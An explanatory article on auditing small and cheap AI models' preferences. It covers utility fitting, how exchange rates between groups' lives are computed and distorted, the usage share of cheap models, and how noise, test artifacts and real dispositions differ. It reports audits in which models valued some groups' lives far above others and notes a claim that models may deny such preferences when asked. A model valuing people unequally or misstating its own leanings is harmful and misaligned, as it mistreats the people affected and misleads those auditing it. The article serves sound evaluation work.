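# Telling noise from real values when auditing small, widely used AI models

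## How a model's preferences are measured, and the odd results from small models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will say which of two outcomes is better when asked, and since 2025 researchers have used such questions to audit them. An audit is a systematic test of a model's behaviour, by its maker or an outsider, that produces a reported finding. In a preference audit, the tester gives the model thousands of pairs of outcomes, records which one it picks each time, and uses the picks to place every outcome on a scale. The finding may be a ranking of countries or religions, or an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one group count as much as one life in another.

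Auditors put these questions to both large and small models. In the commercial sense, a small model is one of the cheaper ones its maker offers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano or Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In the technical sense, a small model has few parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, is a common example. Some of the strangest audit results come from models that are small in the commercial sense, and these results are hard to interpret.

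The best-known case is a set of exchange rates published in October 2025 by a researcher who writes as Arctotherium. They show how a range of models then in use valued saving people from terminal illness, depending on race, sex, immigration status and other traits. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model, favoured women over men and put a small premium on non-binary people. GPT-5 Mini favoured women much more strongly, valuing them over men at 4.35 to 1. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano had strong preferences in every category, and these differed enough from GPT-5's that Arctotherium classed the two small models separately. The one thing they shared with GPT-5 was a low ranking for white people, men and agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations.

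Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the most extreme figure. It valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as ICE agents, and more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. Yet it ranked "illegal aliens", a harsher label for much the same people, below every other group except ICE agents.

Not all cheap models show such departures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lower-priced Google model, gave almost the same results as GPT-5 on race, and Grok 4 Fast, the quick version of xAI's Grok 4, treated the races and sexes roughly equally. The word "valued" is shorthand throughout, because no model stated any of these ratios. They come from a calculation with several steps, each of which affects how much to trust the result.

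### From forced choices to utilities

The procedure comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety. Arctotherium reran the paper's exchange-rate experiment because the original was ten months old and newer models had been released.

Measuring a model's preferences begins with a forced choice. Researchers give the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only the letter. One example pairs saving the weights of an OpenAI model from deletion with saving a child from terminal illness. The prompt offers no option for "neither" or "equal". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so that every outcome appeared as both A and B, and in most experiments they sampled ten answers to each prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance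 enters a model's replies, to 1.0; at zero, the model should give its most likely answer every time.

Suppose the pair is "ten people from group X are saved" against "ten people from group Y are saved". The model picks X nine times out of ten when X is listed first and five times out of ten when X is listed second. That makes 14 picks out of 20, a choice frequency of 0.70 for X. Averaging over the two orders matters because a model that always replied "A" would pick X ten times in one order and never in the other. Its frequency would be 0.50, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference.

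Their main set held 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair ten times in each order would have taken about two and a half million queries per model, so they started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a rough scale to the answers. They then asked about pairs whose outcomes were close together on that scale or had appeared in few comparisons so far, and refitted the scale after each round.

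The scale itself is a set of utilities, numbers attached to outcomes so that differences between them predict the choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone; *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applied the same approach to views on teaching, traces it to his law of comparative judgment of 1927. The assumption is that an outcome's utility wobbles from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model picks whichever outcome happens to stand higher at that moment. If the two wobbles are independent, the probability of picking A over B is

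P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance along the bell curve into the share of the curve lying below it. Equal means give Φ(0), which is one half. The further μA rises above μB, the closer the probability comes to one. Large values of σ pull it back towards one half.

If the frequency is again 0.70 and both standard deviations are 1, the gap between the means must be 0.524 × √2, or about 0.74, because Φ reaches 0.70 at 0.524. In practice, a computer adjusts the means and standard deviations of all the outcomes together until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. Only the differences between means are meaningful, since adding 5 to every mean would leave every prediction unchanged.

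The fit also makes testable predictions. If the model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two utility gaps add up to 1.48, and the formula predicts that it will pick A over C about 85% of the time. If the model usually picked C over A instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities could describe them. Auditors test the predictions by leaving some pairs out of the fitting and counting how often the fitted utilities predict which option the model picks.

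The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which replaces the bell curve with a logistic one. Each outcome gets a strength s, and

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

A frequency of 70% now corresponds to a strength gap of 0.85, and two such gaps in a row predict a frequency of 84%, close to the Thurstonian 85%. Chess ratings use the same mathematics. The Thurstonian version also has a separate σ for each outcome, so it can represent an outcome on which the model's answers are unusually erratic.

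Both statistical models assume that all outcomes sit on a single scale, whatever else the prompt contains. Tim, a researcher who used Bradley-Terry to rank what AI models favour in ordinary chat answers, warned that preferences could depend heavily on context. In that work, the scale's accuracy in predicting held-out comparisons ranged from 62% for OpenAI's small o4-mini to 88% for Grok 4, where guessing would score 50%. The figure for the full-size o3 was 63%, almost the same as for o4-mini.

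### From utilities to exchange rates

An exchange rate needs one more layer. The tester writes outcomes with different quantities, such as one person from group X saved, then ten, then a hundred, and obtains a utility for each. Mazeika and colleagues then drew a curve through the points for each group:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

N is the number of people. The slope a sets how much utility rises when N is multiplied by a given factor, and b is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) is zero. Because of the logarithm, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The researchers dropped a group from the results if the curve fitted it badly (a mean squared error above 0.05).

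To find how many people from Y equal one person from X, set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

aY·ln(N) + bY = bX, so N = e^((bX − bY) / aY)

If both groups in the small example have a slope of 0.5, with bX at 0.74 and bY at 0, then ln(N) is 0.74 / 0.5 = 1.48, and N is about 4.4. A model that picks X over Y seven times in ten, at equal numbers, then has an exchange rate of 4.4 to 1, which is close to GPT-5 Mini's figure for women and men. The slope and deviations are invented, so the example does not reconstruct the audit, but it shows that a fairly mild lean in the answers can produce a ratio that sounds like a settled judgment on the worth of men.

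The exponential causes most of the distortion in the exchange rate. The table shows the exchange rate for different leans, with both standard deviations held at 1, first for a model that responds well to numbers (slope 0.5) and then for one that responds half as much (slope 0.25).

| X picked over Y at equal numbers | Utility gap | Rate with a = 0.5 | Rate with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 2.0 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
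| 70% | 0.74 | 4.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 11 to 1 | 117 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 38 to 1 | 1,400 to 1 |

Two answers more or fewer out of twenty would change the 4.4 to 11 or to 2.0. A real fit pools thousands of comparisons, so no single pair affects the result that much, but the rate is still sensitive to small changes in the answers. The slope matters just as much. A rate of 7,000 to 1 requires the gap in b to be almost nine times the slope. With a slope of 0.5, the model would have to pick the favoured group 99.9% of the time, but with a slope of 0.1, it would have to do so only 73% of the time. A model with the lower slope hardly distinguishes one life from a hundred, so it takes an enormous number of lives to make up even a modest gap. Two models with the same published ratio could therefore behave very differently. A rate may also exceed the largest quantity in any of the prompts,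 in which case it depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

When the slopes differ between groups, the exchange rate depends on how many people are being compared. If Y's slope were 0.4 in the example, one person from X would equal about 6.4 people from Y, but ten people from X would equal about 113, or about 11 each. Mazeika and colleagues combined the comparisons in both directions, X in terms of Y and Y in terms of X, to report one reciprocal figure for each pair.

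### What the original study claimed

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They argued that the models' choices are consistent enough with one another for a utility function to describe them, increasingly so in larger models, and that value systems have therefore emerged in AI "in a meaningful sense". In their view, a model does more than repeat opinions from its training text.

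They offered three kinds of evidence. The utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results, as it should be for a consistent agent under decision theory. Simple linear formulas could predict an outcome's utility from the larger models' internal activations. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

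The exchange rates drew most of the attention. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as ten Christian lives. It valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues added that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, and they concluded that only large-scale analysis of choices reveals such preferences. They also tried to change a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on questions held back from training.

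Some of these results bear more directly than others on a ratio like GPT-5 Mini's. A good overall fit shows that one scale can summarise a model's choices across hundreds of varied outcomes, but most of those comparisons are easy. An exchange rate between two groups depends on a few curves within that scale, where the gaps may be small. A model can therefore fit well overall and still have a poorly determined ratio between men and women.

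### Audits of newer small models

The models in Arctotherium's audit are now more than a year old. Cheap models now on sale include OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The software developer Simon Willison lists both at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an exchange-rate audit of either model.

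The Center for AI Safety has followed up its own study with *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), which ranks people, companies and countries by how much each AI favours them. But the dashboard covers flagship models. Its method notes list Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The design has also changed. The dashboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, asks each AI for a brief reason before it chooses, and asks each question twice, with the order of the options swapped. Its questions compare names without quantities, so they yield a ranking but no rate of exchange between lives.

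Researchers have tested the newest small models on related questions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 fill in survey ratings about people's motives on behalf of 200 invented respondents per condition. This measures how the model portrays people, which may differ from what it would choose. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to code political texts and found that its output was not deterministic even at temperature zero. *PowerBench* (2026) compared how readily 24 models, including Luna's predecessor GPT-5.6 Luna, refuse a request depending on who stands to gain power from it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini for a bias towards "yes" or "no" when answering moral questions.

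*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent preference audit of small models. It fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models as groundwork for a different experiment. Two of the seven are small, GPT-5.4 mini in the commercial sense and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B in the technical sense. Each model answered a median of about 9,100 forced choices in each of four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies), at temperature zero and with the options shown in both orders. The fitted scale predicted 94% of held-out choices for both small models, the same as the average for all seven. In the three domains with quantities, the models almost always ranked more lives above fewer lives of the same kind.

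GPT-5.4 mini's ranking for religions looks much less extreme than the 2025 ratios. Its three highest outcomes were saving a thousand atheists, Jews or Buddhists, with utilities from 2.11 to 2.21. Its three lowest were saving a single Christian, Hindu or Muslim, with utilities from −2.17 to −1.98. Most of the difference in utility between the top and bottom therefore came from the number of people saved. These figures imply a slope of roughly 0.6, at which the gap between the lowest and third-lowest single life amounts to an exchange rate of about 1.4 to 1. Zhou and Ackerman list only the ends of each ranking, so larger ratios between other religions remain possible. They also did not test sex or immigration status, the categories in which GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out.

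### Error or preference

A ratio like GPT-5 Mini's 4.35 may be an error caused by chance or by the design of the test, in which case it would change if the tester reran the questions or reworded them. Or it may be a real preference, meaning that the model tends to favour women over men and would do so in other wordings and other tasks. A maker who confuses the two could retrain the model to remove a fault that lies in the questionnaire, or dismiss a real bias and leave it in a product that people use.

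There are several reasons to suspect error. The exponential step can turn a slight preference into a large ratio, and critics of the original study have objected to the wording of its prompts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) also found that exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47 when the same choice arose inside a different writing task. A ratio of 4.35 is not much larger than that shift, but a ratio of 7,000 is.

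However, the errors in Arctotherium's audit, if they were errors, mostly ran in the same direction. Most of the models, which came from several companies, ranked white people, men and ICE agents low, whereas chance alone would have scattered the results. Claude Haiku 4.5's results on race also resembled those of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet valued a white life at an eighth of a black one and an eighteenth of a South Asian one, and Haiku at about a twelfth and a seventeenth. When Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to the small GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors and with different option labels, the utilities stayed highly correlated. Such agreement is evidence against chance, but weaker evidence against a fault in the test, since all the models were given the same test.

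Haiku's split between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" could reflect either noise or a real preference. A preference about people should survive a change of label, and this one did not. But a model trained on text in which opposing political camps use the two phrases might have a stable preference for one camp's wording. That would be a real tendency, even if it has little to do with whose lives the model would save.

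## How much real use goes to small and cheap models

A wrong verdict on a model does more harm the more people and programs rely on that model. It is roughly true that cheap models process most of the text handled by deployed AI, but they don't account for most of the spending. For models with few parameters, or models that run on people's own machines, no one has good enough figures to say whether they account for most use.

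### Three meanings of "small"

"Small" can mean that a model has a low price, has few parameters, or fits on a laptop or phone. Makers signal the low price with names such as Flash, Mini, Nano, Haiku and, at OpenAI since 2026, Luna. These names don't reliably indicate how many parameters a model has or whether it fits on a laptop or phone. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, introduced its V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new family, but it has 552 billion parameters, 69 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

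The model can still be cheap because it is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, lists the active parameters, those used for a given token, on its product page *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). There are 8 billion for text the model reads and 16 billion for text it writes. Computation depends mostly on the active parameters, but memory depends on the total, since the next token may use any expert. At four bits per parameter, a common compression for home use, each billion parameters takes half a gigabyte.

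| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 to 16 billion | 276 GB |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 275 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB |

Only the last two models in the table would fit on an ordinary laptop. The first needs even more space than the table shows, because vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists 196 billion parameters of stored memory in addition to the 552 billion. Nemotron 3 Ultra is almost as large, and OpenRouter offers a version of it for free. Makers of closed models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders know only that these models are cheap.

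A cheap model can still be capable, so its odd answers in an audit may not come from a weak network. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash beats the company's earlier V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. If V4.1 Flash gave a strange exchange rate, its size would be a poor explanation.

### Cheap models lead by volume

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by the number of input and output tokens they process. In the week to December 7, 2026, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 77.8 trillion tokens. The original version was second with 13 trillion, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with 12.6 trillion. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's expensive line, was fourth with 9.8 trillion. Five Flash models and GPT-6 Luna accounted for 84% of the tokens in the top ten. Claude Haiku 5.5 was not in the weekly top ten, though it ranked tenth on the last day.

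By two outlets' figures, one cheap model handled more than a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-November. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a weekly token ranking from a Chinese technology site, gives the October version of V4.1 Flash 59.2 trillion of 211 trillion tokens in the week to November 15. That is 28%, a record for a single model. For the following week, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives it 65 trillion of 210 trillion, or 31%. Yicai Global also reports that the total grew 8.2% from the week before, which implies about 194 trillion tokens for the week in which DoNews has 211 trillion, so the model's share is uncertain by a few points.

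The pattern also appears outside OpenRouter. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar gateway for businesses' live applications. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July 2026, 70% more than the next model. In April, all of DeepSeek's models together had processed under 1%.

### Models with few parameters

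The best evidence on parameter counts is older and suggests the opposite. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, without seeing the text. They divided open models, whose weights anyone can download, into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Over the year to November 2025, small models lost share to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models.

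This finding is compatible with the success of the Flash models. Aubakirova and colleagues sorted models by total parameters, so they counted Qwen3 235B A22B as large although only 22 billion of its parameters are active. By that rule, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is large too. Its use rose in 2026 because of its low price, and if anything this has further reduced the share of models that the study would count as small. The study's size comparison also leaves out closed models, which still served about two thirds of all tokens in late 2025, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 Mini or Claude Haiku was gaining or losing share.

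A bigger gap, which the OpenRouter study acknowledges, is that OpenRouter cannot count models people run on their own hardware. These are most often small models, so their total use may have grown while their share on the platform fell. Mozilla.ai, which makes software for working with open models, published a reply based on this point. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* argues that many small models run uncounted on consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, doing jobs such as translation on a phone, summarising and processing private data. This is plausible, but the article gives no usage figures and ends by recommending Mozilla.ai's own tool for tracking local use. The argument is a good reason not to extend the OpenRouter decline to all small models, but it does not establish that local use is large.

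Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, would be an imperfect substitute. One download may get an afternoon of use from a hobbyist or a year of use on a company's server, and automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. None of these usage studies reports downloads by model size. They also don't show which models answer people who use chatbots for free, which may be the more serious omission. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude consumer apps and web products, along with makers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms and company servers. A maker that gave its free users a cheap model could expose far more people to it than these rankings suggest.

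### Why developers choose cheap models

Price is the most obvious reason. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request had grown to about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. The table shows what a request of that size costs at the prices Willison and OpenRouter list. Rows marked "April" use Willison's April 2026 table, and the DeepSeek row uses the price many of its hosts charge.

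| Model | Dollars per million tokens, in / out | Cost of a million average requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.50 | $800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 / 1.20 | $2,280 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (April) | 1 / 5 | $8,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 / 7.50 | $12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 5 / 25 | $40,000 |

The price difference is a few cents at most for a single question, but it matters to a company that sorts a million emails a month. Haiku's price also fell by 90% within one year. A cheap tier is cheap relative to its maker's other models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the cheapest of the three Gemini 4 models that Willison compares, yet it costs 15 times as much as Haiku 5.5.

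Price cuts in the summer of 2026 give unusually direct evidence that price drives use. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but left the price of its top model, Sol, unchanged (Willison, 2026). According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra between July 27 and August 14, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. General enthusiasm for OpenAI cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI sold all three models over the same weeks. Most of the gain displaced use of other companies' models.

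Low prices matter most for automated work. An agent, a program in which a model acts in repeated steps, typically sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long by the end, but the model has read about 2.5 million. Makers reduce the cost with caching, which reuses the results of earlier reading. Many hosts of V4.1 Flash charge $0.006 per million tokens for cached input, a fiftieth of the usual price. DoNews gave cheap caching as one reason for the model's growth in October, along with its suitability for loops of reading, acting and checking. The apps that send it the most traffic are agents. Hermes Agent sends the most, followed by Claude Code, the coding tool of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic. In November, Meta released its smallest model, Muse Ember, for the same market. It is meant for calling tools,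 coding subtasks, parsing documents and routing, which means deciding which model should handle a request.

Speed matters for similar reasons, because a delay that is tolerable once becomes tedious over 50 steps. V4.1 Flash produces about 50 to 230 tokens a second, depending on the host.

Free access attracts a lot of use that later disappears. MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost about 55% of its weekly tokens on OpenRouter when its free period ended. An early version of Muse Ember was popular while it was free and anonymous, but the paid model did not make the top twenty in its first week.

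Developers don't always choose which model they use. DeepSeek announced that from September 14, 2026, it would answer all requests for V4 Pro with the smaller V4.1 Flash, at the lower price, until a new Pro model was ready. It also released the October version of Flash under the same API name, so existing programs switched to it without code changes. An auditor who tested "deepseek-flash" in September and again in November would have tested two different checkpoints, or sets of trained weights, and could easily mistake differences between them for noise.

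Running a model locally saves money and keeps data in-house, but employers seem slow to adopt it. *Smaller, cheaper AI can do most jobs. Do employers need LLMs?* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which models small enough for a laptop or phone could handle 88.7% of everyday chat and reasoning tasks. The figure measures what the models can do and is little evidence of what people use them for. David Nicholson, an adviser at the Futurum Group, told Dunham that local models could cut the cost of generating output by about 80%, yet almost no large organisation is set up to choose a model for each task. Most buy whatever comes with their existing Microsoft or Google contract.

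### Tokens, money and people

Cheap models look much less important when use is measured by spending instead of tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows open models processing 29% of its gateway's tokens in June for under 4% of the money, so their average token cost about a tenth as much as a closed model's. In July their share rose to 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending. Not all open models are cheap, but these figures give an idea of how much the two measures can differ. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* estimated spending for 30 apps on OpenRouter in April at $74.6 million. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for a third of that, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed the most tokens.

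Token use and spending have moved further apart during 2026. Between early January and mid-November, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose only 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Spending may be the better measure for studying the AI business, since it indicates where customers see the most value, but it is misleading for an auditor because a low price doesn't reduce the harm done by a model's biased choice.

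Counting requests comes closer to counting decisions, and it changes the ranking again. In the week beginning October 19, Typesafe's JEV 1.13 ranked first among named models on OpenRouter's list for short requests, with 603 million. GLM 5.3 Flash had 406 million and GPT-6 Luna had 267 million. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which led by tokens at the time, had 215 million. JEV was not in the top ten by tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model from 2025, still received 89 million short requests that week, so audits of older cheap models still have some practical value.

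None of these measures gives the number of people affected, and OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending. The agent in the earlier example reads 2.5 million tokens to finish one task for one programmer. A recruitment tool could use the same number of tokens to read 2,500 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, and a biased model might treat some of those applicants unfairly.

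### How a slight bias can outweigh a large one

A bias's reach is roughly the product of three numbers: how many requests the model receives, what share of them involve a choice the bias could affect, and how far the bias shifts that choice. Suppose two models each choose between equally good candidates from groups X and Y. A fair model would pick X half the time. The figures below are invented, except for the last row, which converts each model's lean into an exchange rate using the method described earlier, with standard deviations of 1 and a slope of 0.5.

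| | Model A, heavily used | Model B, rarely used |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per week | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Requests that involve such a choice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| How often the model picks X | 52% | 80% |
| Extra choices in favour of X per week | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Exchange rate in an audit | 1.15 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Model A's bias changes almost seven times as many decisions as Model B's, though Model B would get the headlines. Model A's bias is only a fifteenth the size, but the model is used a hundred times as much.

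The second row is the most doubtful. If Model A mainly wrote code and only one request in 10,000 involved a choice between people, it would change 2,000 decisions a week, fewer than Model B. This is plausible for the models that lead the token rankings. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 to more than half by late that year. Among open models, the largest category was role-play, where a bias might affect a story but not anyone's job application. A maker can estimate the share of requests that involve a choice between people from its own logs, while an outside auditor usually has to guess. The calculation also assumes that the lean found in a questionnaire carries over to real work.

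A slight bias is also hard to detect. A model that picks X 52% of the time would pick it an average of 10.4 times in the 20 answers per pair that Mazeika and colleagues collected, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Estimating the frequency to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent answers. At Luna's prices, those answers would cost about two dollars, even with requests of average length.

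## Noise, artifact and disposition defined

An auditor who finds a lean of any size still has to work out what caused it. If a model picks group X over group Y 70% of the time, that figure may reflect noise, an artifact of the test, a disposition of the model, or a mix of these.

For any exact prompt, the model has some probability p of picking X. Noise is the gap between p and the share of X picks in a limited number of answers. It changes when the tester asks the same question again, and it averages out over repeats. In about 6% of 20-answer tests, a model with no preference (p = 0.5) will pick X at least 14 times.

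An artifact is a stable pattern caused by the test's design. It persists when the tester reruns the same prompt, but it disappears or reverses when the tester changes an irrelevant feature, such as which outcome is listed first.

A disposition is a tendency to favour something, provided the tendency persists when the prompt is reworded and predicts the model's choices in new cases. A model can have a disposition to pick women over men in the same sense that glass has a disposition to break when struck. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings or intentions.

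The 70% lean in the earlier worked example combined a disposition and an artifact. The model picked X 90% of the time when X came first and 50% when it came second. If those shares are the true probabilities, the model picks X 20 percentage points more often than an even split on average, and the order moves the result by 20 points in either direction. A tester who always listed X first would have reported an exchange rate of 38 to 1 instead of 4.4 to 1.

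Some dispositions hold only in one context, meaning a particular task or assigned role. A model might favour women when asked whom to save, but treat the sexes equally when ranking job applications. The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks suggest that context often matters. The table shows what should happen to a lean under each explanation.

| What the tester changes | Noise | Artifact | Disposition in one context | Disposition across contexts |
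|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reruns the prompt) | Varies | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Order, labels or phrasing | Varies | Disappears or reverses | Stays | Stays |
| The outcomes, within the same design | Varies | Often stays | Stays | Stays |
| The task | Varies | Depends on the new format | Disappears or reverses | Stays |

An artifact can carry over to new outcomes if the tester presents them in the same way. Success on new outcomes is therefore good evidence of a disposition only when the tester has also varied the irrelevant features.

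### Why a repeatable answer can be invalid

Psychologists distinguish reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that always replies "A" is perfectly reliable, but its answers contain no information about the outcomes.

A model that always picks the first option can appear to have well-ordered values. Suppose the tester always lists the two outcomes alphabetically. The model then picks Buddhists over Christians, Christians over Hindus, and Buddhists over Hindus. Its choices are never circular, and a utility function fits them perfectly and predicts every pair left out of the fitting. Asking about each pair in both orders reveals the problem, because each outcome then wins exactly half the time.

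Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls such results "measurement phantoms". They look like psychological traits but come from the test. In one example, GPT-4's accuracy on a puzzle about a person's false belief fell from 97.5% to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it. In another, changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" altered models' moral judgments. Rerunning either prompt word for word would not have revealed the problem. In addition to repetition, Lin therefore requires claims about a model's traits to show that equivalent wordings give equivalent results and that scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts.

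Reliability is still necessary, since a score that changes at random on every run cannot measure anything stable. But it rules out only noise.

### Why fitting a utility function proves little

Researchers often treat a utility function's good fit to a model's choices as a sign that the model has coherent preferences, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* does. Some philosophers think this test is too easy to pass. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) credits Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014) with the point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Grace (2021) recounts a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that even a creature that just twitches on the ground is maximising some utility function, one that scores exactly those twitches highly.

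Inconsistent choices can be made to look consistent by describing the outcomes finely enough. If "X saved, listed first" and "X saved, listed second" count as different outcomes, a model that always picks option A has a high utility for whatever is listed first. Circular choices also become consistent if an outcome's utility can depend on the alternative it is compared with.

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices is much less trivial if the tester fixes the list of outcomes in advance. Three outcomes make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, six of which fit a ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3.6 million, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. A model picking at random would almost never produce one of these. The utility function can also fail to predict held-out choices.

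Ajayi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on outcomes from the set used by Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote stronger and weaker versions of each outcome to make seven steps from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, in both orders, and fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings. On the remaining 20%, the formula's average AUC across 16 model configurations was 0.92. AUC is the chance that the formula scores a trial in which the model picked the outcome higher than one in which it did not, so guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the seven steps, the average AUC fell to 0.66, which shows that the strength of an outcome helped to predict choices that were not used to fit the formula.

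Successful prediction shows that the fit isn't trivial, but it doesn't show what produces the choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. The description predicts the machine's behaviour at the counter quite well. It would fail if a customer collapsed, because the machine wouldn't call for help as a teller would. Similarly, a utility function fitted to a model's questionnaire answers could fail to predict how the model sorts job applications.

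No amount of behavioural data can, on its own, identify an agent's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into its preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. They prove that any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. GPT-5 Mini's answers would fit a preference for women and a planner that picks the preferred option. They would equally fit a preference for men and a planner that picks the least preferred option, or no preference and a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations are among the simplest.

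The proof was written about inferring human values, but it applies to any agent. An auditor who only wants to forecast a model's choices can mostly ignore it, since all three explanations predict the same choices. It does matter for distinguishing artifact from disposition, which depends on which features count as irrelevant. The auditor has to decide this before looking at the answers. For example, the order of two names is irrelevant to whose life is worth more, but a study of ballot design may be measuring the effect of that order.

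### What a "value" in a model could be

Researchers also disagree about what a stable lean would be evidence of. Mazeika and colleagues treat values as a stable property of the model. The best argument for this is that the model answers each question in a separate conversation, so it cannot see its earlier answers and match them. If answers to thousands of separate questions still fit on one scale, something in the trained weights must be making them consistent. Some inconsistency does not defeat this argument, because human judgments vary with framing too, which is why Mazeika and colleagues record probabilities instead of single answers. Training may also favor consistency. An agent that would pay to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X can lose money indefinitely, so training that rewards good results should discourage circular choices.

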